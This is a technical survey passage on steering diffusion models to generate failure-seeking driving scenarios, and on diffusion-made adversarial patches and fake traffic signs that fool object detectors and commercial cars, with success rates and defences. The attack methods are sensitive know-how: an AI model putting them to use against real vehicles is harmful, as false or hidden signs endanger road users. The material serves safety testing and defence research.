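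The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the condition, and the weight $w$ amplifies it. With $w=0$ the model is an ordinary conditional one, and with $w=-1$ it ignores the condition. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, so the difference acts like the gradient of a classifier that recognises $c$. This would be exact if the estimates were perfect, but Ho and Salimans point out that with real networks the difference is generally not the gradient of any classifier.

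Classifier-free guidance replaced classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol proposed in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Classifier guidance shifts each denoising step along the gradient of a separate classifier, which has to be trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans also raised the concern that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on it, and *Generative Models* (2026) calls the added term the "adversarial gradient". Someone who wants good pictures has reason to avoid this effect, but a tester can use it by taking the gradient from the detector under test.

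Both kinds of guidance reduce variety. When Dhariwal and Nichol applied strong classifier guidance to a model already conditioned on the class, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.69 to 0.88, while recall (the share of real images that the generated ones cover) fell from 0.63 to 0.32. A test generator with low recall produces convincing cases but leaves out many kinds.

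Rempe, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Trace and Pace*, applied classifier-free guidance to TRACE, their model of pedestrian trajectories. This method drops conditions at random during training, so they could combine datasets that have detailed maps with others that have more varied motion but no maps. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) describes a variant that matches the results of classifier-free guidance but works on models trained without this random dropping, so a tester with an existing conditional model may not need to retrain it.

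### Deriving gradient guidance

Gradient guidance lets the user choose an objective after training. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, adapted the idea from images to trajectories. Let $r(x_0)$ be the reward for a finished sample, and let $O$ be the event that the sample is "optimal", with probability

$$p(O\mid x_0)=\exp\big(r(x_0)\big).$$

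A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward must not be positive. *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (2024) ensures this by subtracting the largest attainable reward. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution that guidance aims for:

$$p(x_0\mid O)\ \propto\ p(x_0)\,\exp\big(r(x_0)\big).$$

Each additional unit of reward multiplies a sample's natural probability by $e$, or about 2.7. If the reward is zero for every failure and minus infinity for everything else, the result is exactly the failure distribution. However, that reward has no useful gradient, so guidance requires a graded reward, such as one that rises as two vehicles get closer. This favours near misses as well as failures.

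To draw samples, one conditions every denoising step on $O$:

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,O)\ \propto\ p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p(O\mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first factor is the model's usual Gaussian, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The second has no convenient form in general, so the derivation replaces its logarithm with a straight line near $\mu$:

$$\log p(O\mid x_{t-1})\approx (x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g+\text{const},\qquad g=\nabla_x\log p(O\mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}.$$

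Adding this to the logarithm of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+(x_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2g\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{const}.$$

The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of $\mu+\sigma_t^2g$. In practice, users put the gradient of the reward in place of $g$ and multiply it by a strength $\alpha$:

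$$\tilde\mu=\mu+\alpha\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla r(\mu).$$

This only approximates the intended distribution. The straight line is accurate only if the log-probability curves little across the width of the Gaussian, which becomes true as the number of denoising steps grows. A more stubborn error comes from using $\nabla r(\mu)$, because the reward applies to finished samples and $\mu$ is still noisy. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the exact guidance term is the gradient of

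$$R_t(x_t)=\log\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0))\mid x_t\big],$$

where the expectation covers every finished sample that the unguided model could still reach from $x_t$. Nobody can compute this expectation directly. Common substitutes are the average reward of those samples and the reward of the average sample. *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that their gradients differ from the exact one and from each other.

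An invented example shows that the difference can be large. Suppose the reward is 0 if the adversarial vehicle hits the ego vehicle and −10 otherwise, and let $q$ be the probability of a collision given the current noisy sample. The exact function is $\log(q+(1-q)e^{-10})$, and the average reward is $-10(1-q)$. At $q=0.01$, a small increase in $q$ raises the exact function by about 100 times that increase, but the average reward by only 10 times. At $q=0.5$, the factor is about 2 for the exact function and still 10 for the average reward. Guidance based on the average reward is therefore too weak while a collision is unlikely and too strong once it is likely.

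The strength $\alpha$ also changes the target, from $p(x_0)\exp(r(x_0))$ to $p(x_0)\exp(\alpha r(x_0))$. Dhariwal and Nichol had to raise it when guiding an unconditional model, because at a strength of 1 their classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, yet the images visibly did not. Users therefore tend to choose $\alpha$ by looking at the output. Lu and colleagues instead trained an additional network to estimate the exact term. Their method outperformed earlier ones on most of their control tasks, but was about as good as classifier guidance on class-conditional images. The approximation is probably acceptable for testers who only want to find failures, but the guided samples do not directly show how likely those failures are.

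### Guiding the noisy mean or the predicted clean sample

The formula for $\tilde\mu$ evaluates the objective on a noisy trajectory, where distances and speeds may be meaningless. Rempe and colleagues warn that this can cause numerical problems for objectives written as formulas, and that learned objectives need training at every noise level. TRACE instead applies the objective to $\hat x_0$, the network's current prediction of the clean sample:

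$$\tilde x_0=\hat x_0+\alpha\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_0).$$

The sampler then computes the mean of the next step as if the network had predicted $\tilde x_0$. The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy input $x_t$, so it has to be backpropagated through the denoising network, which adds computation to each step. According to Rempe and colleagues, the samples are better and meet the user's objectives more closely.

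Clean guidance has a weakness early in denoising, when $\hat x_0$ is roughly an average of many possible results. If a car could pass an obstacle on either side, the average path may run straight into it. Guidance then evaluates the objective on a path that no finished sample would follow.

Neither form of guidance requires retraining the diffusion model. Whether the driving system must be differentiable depends on the objective. Maximising a detector's error requires passing the gradient through the detector or a differentiable substitute. To bring a vehicle close to the ego vehicle, a tester can run the planner, hold its planned path fixed and differentiate only the distance. Safe-Sim, by Chang and colleagues, uses clean guidance and works with both rule-based and learned planners. However, when the path is fixed, the gradient does not account for the planner's response, so the ego vehicle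 may brake and avoid the collision.

### CTG, a traffic model guided by rules

Controllable Traffic Generation (CTG), which Zhong and colleagues built in 2022, was the first model to apply this kind of guidance to rules for road traffic. It guides their trajectory model described earlier, in which a unicycle model turns generated actions into positions and speeds. A user states a rule, and the reward is how well a trajectory satisfies it.

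The rules are formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A formula combines simple inequalities with words such as "and", "always" and "eventually". Each formula has a robustness, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule with some margin and negative if it breaks it. For a speed limit that must always hold, the robustness is

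$$\rho=\min_s\,(v_{\max}-v_s),$$

where $v_s$ is the speed at moment $s$ of the trajectory. With a limit of 14 m/s and speeds of 12, 13 and 15 m/s, it is −1.

Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, explain how longer formulas work. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, "always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. CTG's stop-sign rule, for example, requires any vehicle in the stop region to eventually stop there and stay stopped for a set time. A strict minimum depends only on the worst moment, so its gradient carries no information about the others. Meng and Fan avoid this with a smooth approximation.

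At each of CTG's 100 denoising steps, the network's prediction gives the mean $\mu^{(0)}$ of the next step. Zhong and colleagues run this mean through the unicycle model, calculate the robustness, and follow its gradient back through the equations of motion to the actions. If a car is too fast at one moment, the gradient corrects the accelerations leading up to that moment. For rules about several vehicles, such as avoiding collisions, CTG denoises all of them together so that the gradient can adjust each one.

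CTG can take several gradient steps within one denoising step. After inner step $j$ it limits the total change in each number to the noise level $\beta_t$:

$$\Delta\mu=\text{clip}\big(\mu^{(j)}-\mu^{(0)},\,-\beta_t,\,\beta_t\big),\qquad \mu^{(j)}\leftarrow\mu^{(0)}+\Delta\mu.$$

The published algorithm shows the absolute value of the difference, which would turn every reduction into an increase, so the code presumably uses the signed difference. Suppose one number in the mean is 0.50 and the gradient would move it to 0.80. At a noise level of 0.05, the change of 0.30 exceeds the limit, so the number becomes 0.55. At a noise level of 0.40, the change is within the limit and the number reaches 0.80.

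The noise level falls during denoising, so guidance can reshape the whole manoeuvre early on but can make only small corrections later. Since $\beta_t$ is a variance below 1, the largest permitted change is smaller than the standard deviation of the random noise added at that step (0.05 against 0.22 in the example). The changes still matter because they can push in the same direction for many steps, whereas the noise does not. Clipping keeps each change small but doesn't ensure that it is the right size. In the analysis by Lu and colleagues, the exact gradient is close to zero at the noisiest steps, where CTG's limit is loosest.

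Zhong and colleagues tested CTG on 100 scenes from nuScenes, each simulated for 20 seconds. They compared it with three earlier traffic models, SimNet, TrafficSim and BITS, and gave each an optimiser with the same objective. In the results below, a lower violation is better, and its unit depends on the rule. A failed vehicle is one that collided or left the road. "Unguided" means CTG without guidance and without selecting the best of several samples.

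| Rule | Violation, unguided | Violation, CTG | Lowest violation among other models | Failed vehicles, unguided | Failed vehicles, CTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 30% | 16% |
| Target speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 0.610 | 30% | 18% |
| No collision | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 30% | 27% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 0.423 | 30% | 46% |
| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 | 1.943 | 1.533 | 30% | 39% |

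CTG had the lowest violation for three of the five rules. When the team combined two rules, such as reaching a waypoint at a given speed, it also did better than the other models on both. But the share of failed vehicles rose under two of the single rules, including the rule about staying on the road, so enforcing one rule can make the traffic worse in other respects. The traffic was usually less realistic too. Its deviation from recorded accelerations and jerk was 0.40 without guidance and between 0.36 and 0.86 with it. The deviation was highest under the target speed rule, for which the team had set the target at half of each vehicle's recorded speed.

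Taking five inner gradient steps instead of one reduced the speed-limit violation only slightly, from 0.019 to 0.016, while raising the realism deviation from 0.36 to 0.46 and the share of failed vehicles from 16% to 20%. Optimising the finished trajectories instead of guiding the denoising was worse on all three measures.

These experiments guided the vehicles to obey rules, mostly with targets close to what the recorded drivers had done, such as waypoints taken from the recordings. They show that a gradient can steer traffic precisely, but not how realistic the traffic remains when the objective is a collision, which is much further from the training data.

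Meng and Fan used rules as a condition instead of a reward. They labelled each nuScenes trajectory by hand as keeping its lane or changing to the left or right, then set the speed limits and distances in the rules so that the trajectory only just satisfied them. Each scene has only one recorded outcome, so they used an optimiser to add others for all three manoeuvres. Their model learned from this larger dataset to follow seven settings, including the manoeuvre, the speed range and the minimum distance to other vehicles. It ran 17 times as fast as the second-best method. Unlike CTG, it needs new data and retraining for each new kind of rule.

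### Starting from a draft, or fixing part of the sample

Partial diffusion starts from a draft $x_{\text{draft}}$ instead of pure noise. The user picks a ratio $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, adds the noise that belongs to step $t_p=\gamma T$, and denoises from there:

$$x_{t_p}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_p}}\,x_{\text{draft}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_p}}\,\epsilon.$$

The noise blurs the details of the draft, and the model replaces them with realistic ones. With the original noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the draft keeps about 72% of its strength at $\gamma=0.25$ and 6% at $\gamma=0.75$. If $\gamma$ is too low, the result keeps the draft's flaws, such as an abrupt swerve. If it is too high, little of the draft remains and the user loses control over the result.

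Partial diffusion can start from a crude draft. Chang and colleagues use simple rules to find where the lanes of two vehicles cross and choose an acceleration that would bring both vehicles to that point, which lets them select the type of collision. Partial diffusion needs no retraining and no gradient, and it can start a car on a manoeuvre that guidance from pure noise would be unlikely to find. It works best when the tester already knows roughly which failure to look for.

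In other cases the user knows part of the sample exactly, for example where a car starts and where it must end up. Janner and colleagues treat this as inpainting, the task of filling in missing parts of a picture. After each denoising step they overwrite the known values, and the model adjusts the rest to fit them over the following steps. They fix the first state of every trajectory this way so that it begins at the vehicle's current position. In a camera image, a user could keep the road and generate only the part that contains a sign.

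Inpainting guarantees the fixed values, but the values generated around them may not fit. If the fixed positions require a car to cover 200 metres in two seconds, the model can only produce a jump or an unrealistic acceleration. Inpainting can also only fix quantities that are in the array the model generates. Diffuser, the model of Janner and colleagues, generates positions and actions together, so a user can fix either. CTG's array contains actions but no positions, and each position results from all the actions before it, so a user has to impose a waypoint through guidance.

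### Selecting samples and searching the latent code

A simple way to find difficult tests for a black-box driving system is to generate many samples, run the system on each and keep the one the system handles worst. This requires no gradients or retraining, and a complete simulation can be used to score each sample. The number of samples needed depends on how common suitable ones are. If a fraction $p$ of samples is suitable, $N$ samples include at least one suitable sample with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a 90% chance of success, a tester needs 22 samples if one in ten is suitable, and about 2,300 if one in a thousand is.

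In CTG's experiments, selection alone achieved little. Keeping the best of several unguided samples reduced the speed-limit violation only from 1.38 to 1.33, because hardly any of the samples obeyed the limit. Guidance alone reduced it to 0.039, and both together to 0.019. *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (2025), a paper on walking robots, explains why the two methods combine well. Gradients make fine adjustments to one trajectory, while ranking several trajectories compensates for gradients that led to a poor one. Selection can also happen repeatedly, as in Challenger, which generates adversarial driving videos.

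A latent code search changes the model's input until the decoded result has the desired property. STRIVE did this with a VAE and an adversarial objective. Diffusion models offer a similar code if the sampler adds no random noise, because the initial noise then determines the sample. But each gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation. The driving system can remain a black box if the search uses an approximation of it, as in STRIVE, or doesn't need gradients.

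Zhong and colleagues found that searching the latent code of TrafficSim, another VAE, cut the average distance by which vehicles missed their waypoint from 7.7 to 2.4 metres. CTG reached 1.9 metres and deviated about a third as much from recorded driving, although TrafficSim was already less realistic before the search. Chang and colleagues report that STRIVE took an average of 427 seconds per scenario and Safe-Sim took 105. A long search also gives the optimiser more chances to exploit errors in the learned model. Janner and colleagues observe that powerful optimisers applied to learned models often produce plans that look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories.

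### Fine-tuning on rewards or preferences

The remaining option is to change the diffusion model itself so that it produces the desired samples without further help. Xiao, Erden and Wang (2025), in *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, first trained a latent diffusion model on nuScenes trajectories and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning. They treat denoising as a series of decisions. The current state is the noisy code $z_t$ with its context $c$, the action is the choice of the next code $z_{t-1}$, and the reward comes only at the end. It is −1 if the decoded trajectory collides with something or leaves the road, depending on the rule, and 0 otherwise. They update the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

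$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\;r\right].$$

With a reward of −1, the update makes every denoising step that led to the bad trajectory less likely. The fraction corrects for the sample having come from an older version of the model, $p_{\text{old}}$, so the team can use each sample for several updates. The formula needs the gradient of the model's probabilities but not of the reward, so the reward could also come from a black-box driving system.

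Fine-tuning reduced the failure rate from 48% to 23% with the collision rule and from 45% to 14% with the off-road rule. The realism deviation rose from 0.35 to 0.66, so the traffic became safer but less like recorded driving. Xiao and colleagues also report lower failure rates than CTG, but this comparison is weak because the two rates are defined differently. CTG's rate, which they took from its publication, is the share of vehicles that fail in a scene, while theirs is the share of scenarios in which one particular vehicle fails. Their traffic is also less realistic than CTG's under the same two rules.

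Their aim was safe background traffic. A tester who wants adversarial vehicles would reward collisions instead, but the model might then learn one reliable way to cause them and repeat it. If nobody can write down a suitable reward, people can compare pairs of scenarios and choose the better test. Fine-tuning can then use a reward learned from these preferences, or directly raise the probability of the preferred samples. With fine-tuning, each new objective requires another round of training, whereas guidance requires only a new formula.

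### The mechanisms compared

Most generators combine several mechanisms. CTG uses conditioning, guidance on the noisy mean, and selection. Safe-Sim uses conditioning, guidance on the clean prediction, partial diffusion, and selection. In the table, "retraining" means retraining a diffusion model that has already been trained on the right kind of data.

| Mechanism | What the user sets | When it acts | Retraining | Must the system under test be differentiable? | How it fails |
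|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | An input such as a map or text | Every denoising step | Yes, unless the model already accepts the input | No | Cannot produce what the training data lack |
| Classifier-free guidance | The input and a weight | Every denoising step | Usually, to drop conditions at random | No | Less variety as the weight increases |
| Guidance on the noisy mean | An objective and its strength | Every denoising step | No | Only if the gradient passes through it | Objective unreliable on noisy samples |
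| Guidance on the predicted clean sample | An objective and its strength | Every denoising step | No | Only if the gradient passes through it | Early predictions average incompatible outcomes; slower steps |
| Partial diffusion | A draft and an amount of noise | At the start of denoising | No | No | Too little noise keeps the draft's flaws; too much erases the draft |
| Fixing part of the sample | The known values | After every denoising step | No | No | The rest may not fit the fixed part |
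| Keeping the best of many | A score and a number of samples | After denoising | No | No | Rare cases take too many samples |
| Searching the latent code | An objective and limits on the search | Repeatedly, around the whole generation | No | Only if the gradient passes through it | Slow; can exploit errors in the model |
| Fine-tuning | A reward or preferences | During additional training | Yes, for each objective | No | Less realism, and possibly less variety |

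## Generated signs and patches that mislead camera perception

To make a conventional adversarial patch, a computer pastes a square image into many photographs, runs a detector on them, and changes each pixel of the patch along the gradient of the detector's error. It also randomly varies the patch's size, angle and brightness so that the patch still works once printed, a technique called expectation over transformation. The result usually looks like coloured noise, which people notice, and it tends to work best on the detector that supplied the gradients. Diffusion models restrict the search to images that resemble photographs or artwork, and some attacks that use them need no search.

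Attempts to make attacks look ordinary predate diffusion models. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered harmless adverts and logos so that a recognition network classified them as traffic signs in over 95% of frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Both used optimised perturbations. Appearing attacks make a detector report an object that is not there, and hiding attacks make it miss one that is.

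### Searching for a patch inside a diffusion model

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) say in *Diffusion to Confusion* that they were the first to use a diffusion model to make natural-looking patches that fool object detectors. Their patches hide people, not road signs, and they present the work as protection against surveillance.

A pretrained latent diffusion model first generates a picture $P$ from a short text. In each round, the method adds a moderate amount of noise to $P$, denoises it in a few steps under the same text, and pastes the result $P'$ onto people in photographs. It then updates $P$ to reduce

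$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\Big(D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I^i_{P'})\,D^{\,j}_{\text{person}}(I^i_{P'})\Big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{tv}}(P').$$

Here $I^i_{P'}$ is photograph $i$ with the patch in it. For each box $j$ that the detector draws, $D_{\text{obj}}$ is the confidence that the box contains an object and $D_{\text{person}}$ is the probability that the object is a person. The maximum selects the person detected with the highest confidence, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The gradient passes back through the detector and the denoising steps, so the method combines partial diffusion with a gradient search. Too little noise gave results like those of earlier GAN methods, and too much made the gradient vanish. Without the text, the patch no longer looked natural by the time it reached a comparable attack strength.

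Lin and colleagues measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports false ones, and set it to 100% for photographs without a patch. Their best diffusion patch reduced the average score across nine detectors to 32%, compared with 37% for a GAN-based patch and 20% for an older noise-like one. However, their best patch was optimised on all nine detectors, while the other two were optimised on one each. The diffusion patches optimised on a single detector reduced the average score to between 38% and 55%, which made them slightly to clearly weaker than the GAN-based patch. Part of the effect comes from covering people up, since a patch of random noise reduced the score to 73%.

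The gain was in how natural the patches looked. In a survey of 114 people, the diffusion patches were judged natural in 69% of votes, compared with 14% for the GAN-based patch and 3% for the noise-like one. Attackers who don't care about appearance still have reason to optimise pixels directly, and researchers continue to develop such methods. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) optimised one patch against two detectors at once. The patch lowered the average precision of three detectors to 28%, compared with 54% for a plain grey patch.

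### Attack images without optimisation

Sato and colleagues' Natural Denoising Diffusion attack uses no search. A text-to-image model draws a familiar object with changes to one or more of four features that people use to recognise it: shape, colour, text and surface pattern. The main experiments use three generators (DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF) and three kinds of object (stop signs, fire hydrants and horses), with 50 images for each combination of changes. Sato and colleagues ran five common detectors on the images (YOLOv3, YOLOv5, DETR, Faster R-CNN and RTMDet). A later version of the dataset has 45,820 images from seven generators.

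The table gives the share of stop-sign images in which the detectors reported a stop sign, averaged over the five.

| Generator | Ordinary stop sign | One feature altered | All four altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 95% | 51–87% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 74% | 37–68% | 28% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 98% | 66–88% | 32% |

The study's best-known result concerns DeepFloyd IF images with altered text. The detectors reported a stop sign in 88% of all of these images, while only 7% of answers from 82 human subjects did. The subjects saw a smaller set, with three images for each text description, which the researchers had picked from those that had already fooled at least one detector.

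The human baseline is also low, at 65% for photographs of real stop signs and 56% for ordinary generated ones. The wording of the question may be the reason. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) reused the question in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, and their version asks whether there is a "real" stop sign in the image. Someone who recognised a stop sign but suspected that the picture was artificial could reasonably answer no. The fall from 56% to 7% is still large, so altering the text clearly affects people, but some of the 93% who answered no may still have recognised a stop sign.

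Stop signs were also a favourable choice. When the generator changed the surface pattern of a fire hydrant, 48% of answers still identified it.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the problem is much worse in diffusion models than in earlier generators, based on a comparison with BigSleep, a text-guided GAN. Detectors found few stop signs in BigSleep's images, but people recognised only 4% of its ordinary stop signs, so the comparison mostly shows that BigSleep draws stop signs poorly.

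### Feedback from the detector

An image that fools a detector on its own may not fool it in a street scene. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) inserted images released by Sato and colleagues into a black frame and into street photographs. YOLOv5 generally detected fewer false stop signs in the street photographs than in the black frame, whichever features the generator had altered. For small images, the result also depended strongly on their position.

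MAGIC uses three language-model agents to adapt the image to the scene. The first writes a description for the image generator, and the second chooses the image's position and size in a photograph of the scene. The third runs the detector, gets a naturalness score from another language model, and revises the request until both results pass a threshold. The method needs no gradients, so the detector can be a black box.

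On six street photographs and three detectors, MAGIC's average success rate was between 79% and 91%, depending on the photograph. Randomly placed images with altered text from the earlier dataset achieved 40% to 50%. MAGIC's images were made with feedback from a detector and the others were not, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the feedback. An ablation, which removed parts of the method, also suggests that feedback matters most. On two of the photographs, the first agent alone succeeded 3% and 1% of the time. Choosing the position as well raised this only to 5%, whereas adding detector feedback to the first agent raised it to 45% and 50%.

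DiffSign, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses gradients instead. It is a latent code search of the kind described earlier, with a sign detector in the loop. The search adjusts the initial noise $x_T$ and the code for the empty caption that classifier-free guidance uses. Its objective is

$$L=\big(1-\cos(E_{\text{img}}(x),E_{\text{text}}(c))\big)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k}\max(0,\,s^\star-s_b)^2.$$

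The first term keeps the picture $x$ close to a description $c$ that leaves out the sign's own features. It measures closeness with CLIP, a pair of networks that encode images ($E_{\text{img}}$) and texts ($E_{\text{text}}$) so that matching pairs get similar codes. The second term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the picture shows the chosen sign. For each of $k$ boxes near the picture, $s_b$ is the detector's score for that sign, and $s^\star$ is the score at which the detector reports the sign.

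To avoid passing the gradient through every denoising step, Ma and colleagues treat the noise $\epsilon$ in the jump formula as a constant, which gives

$$\nabla_{x_T}L\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\,\nabla_{x_0}L.$$

This is crude because the noise estimates in a real denoising chain change with $x_T$, but it is enough for a search that checks each new image against the detector. Generating one attack takes 27 minutes, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two pixel-level methods.

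Ma and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 composites, made by resizing and rotating the images at random and pasting them onto photographs. The average success rate across eight detectors was 83% for DiffSign and 17% for a pixel-level attack, although the pixel-level attack reached 99% on the detector it was optimised for. For images made with Sato and colleagues' method, the average was 15% without the word "STOP" and 46% with it. The 15% is compatible with the earlier 88% because the images, backgrounds and sizes all differ, but the gap shows that the 88% is a poor guide to success rates under other conditions.

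In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a real stop sign in DiffSign's images, compared with 90% in ordinary ones. Only 41% thought DiffSign's images were likely to appear in daily life, so most participants probably found them odd.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies changes across the whole camera image rather than separate signs and patches.

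### Hidden patterns or remaining stop-sign features

Sato and colleagues attribute their results largely to non-robust features, patterns that help a network predict the right label but mean nothing to people. A diffusion model trained on photographs of stop signs could reproduce such patterns even when it draws the wrong shape and colour. Alternatively, the detectors may be responding to visible parts of a stop sign that remain in the images.

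To test their explanation, Sato and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on "robustified" versions, processed to remove non-robust features. Both recognised 93% of the ordinary generated stop signs. When all four visible features were different, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the robustified one labelled 61%. This gap is consistent with non-robust features contributing to the classifications.

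However, the robustified classifier still accepted 92% of the altered DeepFloyd IF images. If the processing did remove the non-robust features, they can hardly be the main reason those images work. The gap for stop signs comes mostly from DALL-E 2, while a similar gap for fire hydrants comes entirely from DeepFloyd IF, a difference the explanation does not predict. The test on horses is uninformative because the robustified classifier failed even on ordinary images. Sato and colleagues call the evidence insufficient to settle the cause.

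They also checked whether generators and detectors merely share quirks of the same training images. They split three small image datasets in half, trained generators and classifiers on each half, and found that classifiers did about as well on images from a generator trained on the other half. This makes memorised images an unlikely cause, but does not rule out patterns common to a whole dataset, which both halves would contain.

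The argument that detectors respond to visible remains of the stop sign is stronger for altered text. An image with the wrong word can still show a red octagon, and detectors seem to rely more on the octagon than on the word. When Ma and colleagues altered one feature at a time in DiffSign images, the detector still identified a stop sign 82% of the time with the text changed, while people did so 19% of the time. With the shape changed, the rates were 62% and 35%. A detector that relies little on text can therefore mistake an image with altered text for a stop sign without any hidden pattern.

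In DiffSign's ablations, the attack also became more effective when the image could contain more of the genuine sign. Without the CLIP term, the success rate on stop signs rose to 89%, but the images often contained the word "STOP" again. For a Chinese speed-limit sign, which the image generator rendered poorly, success rose from 15% to 83% when the search started from a picture of the real sign.

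The labels available to the detectors may matter too. Sato and colleagues' detectors were trained on COCO, a photograph collection with 80 categories, and the stop sign is the only road sign among them. A detector that finds something sign-like therefore has no better label for it. A simple control would run the same detectors on photographs of ordinary blue or rectangular signs. If they labelled many of these as stop signs, diffusion would have little to do with the effect.

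What remains visible probably explains most of the 88%. Non-robust features are a more plausible cause of the detections that persist in 6% to 32% of images when all four features are altered.

### Tests on commercial cars

Sato and colleagues printed 11 images and showed them to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, which displayed a stop sign for 8 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for this success rate is 39% to 94%. The researchers had selected the 11 images for their high scores on other detectors, so the estimate applies only to images chosen in the same way. The prints worked less reliably at other distances, and Sato and colleagues accept that they may pose no immediate threat to a fast-moving car. The test also checked only what the car displayed, so it did not show that the car would brake.

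The memory of a car's sign recognition makes single detections more important than they appear. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four commercial car models for one to three seconds and then removed them. Three of the models still remembered the sign a minute later and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to succeed only once. With $m$ such moments and an independent probability $x$ of success at each, the chances are

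$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-(1-x)^m.$$

For $x=0.5$ and $m=5$, these are 3% and 97%. Successive moments are unlikely to be independent, since an image that fools the detector at one distance will often fool it slightly closer too, but the direction of the effect would be the same.

This helps to explain why older hiding attacks did badly on the four models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed every time, and the overall success rate was 7%. The original papers had reported an average of 52% when they transferred the attacks to other systems. The attacks on the Tesla were appearing attacks, which such a memory would make easier.

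DiffSign's road tests used two commercial cars, one for a false speed limit and the other for a false warning about children crossing. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives past it. Ma and colleagues tested braking in simulation, where the vehicle stopped for DiffSign's image in all ten trials and never for the images from earlier methods, including those with the word "STOP". They say the vehicle registered the earlier images too late to react.

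End-to-end driving models may react differently. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches, apparently not generated by diffusion, on several of these models. The patches reduced one model's performance by at most 3.3%, although digital perturbations degraded it badly.

The three studies with commercial cars share authors at the University of California, Irvine, so their results are not independent of one another. MAGIC comes from a different group, but its physical tests mainly show individual successes.

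### What the tester controls

All four methods let the user describe the desired image, but they differ in what they require from the detector and what they leave to chance.

| Method | What the user sets | What the detector must supply | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion to Confusion (Lin and colleagues) | Text and detector objective | Gradients | How natural the patch still looks after the search |
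| Natural Denoising Diffusion (Sato and colleagues) | Object and altered features | Nothing | Whether the generator complies and the detector errs |
| MAGIC (Xing and colleagues) | Goal, scene and two thresholds | Detection scores | Whether the real scene matches the photograph |
| DiffSign (Ma and colleagues) | Target sign, style and balance of the two terms | Gradients, possibly from a substitute | Which features of the real sign survive |

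A tester who wants to know whether a detector relies on colour needs images that differ only in colour. Text-to-image models don't guarantee this. A model prompted for another colour may also change the lettering, or may leave the colour unchanged. For their comparison of features, Ma and colleagues inspected every image by hand to check that only the intended feature had changed. Sato and colleagues had far too many images to do this, and acknowledge that they could not confirm for every image that people would not see the original object.

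Conditions outside the image, such as lighting, are harder to control. DiffSign's stop-sign image succeeded in 85% of video frames on a sunny day but only 48% at night, while its speed-limit image succeeded in at least 97% in any light. Ma and colleagues do not know why their attacks transfer so well between detectors and conditions, so a tester cannot easily predict which images will also work on another car.

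### Defences

Several defences depend on adversarial patches looking unnatural. One method finds suspicious regions of an image and masks them before detection. It weakened the noise-like patch in Lin and colleagues' comparison but had no effect on their diffusion patch, possibly because its developers had trained it on noise. The same method worked better against DiffSign, reducing the attack's success rate to 58%. A more aggressive defence reduced the rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. The mildest defence preserved 97% of genuine detections but left the attack's success rate at 83%. Compressing or blurring the camera image helped only partly, and only at high strength.

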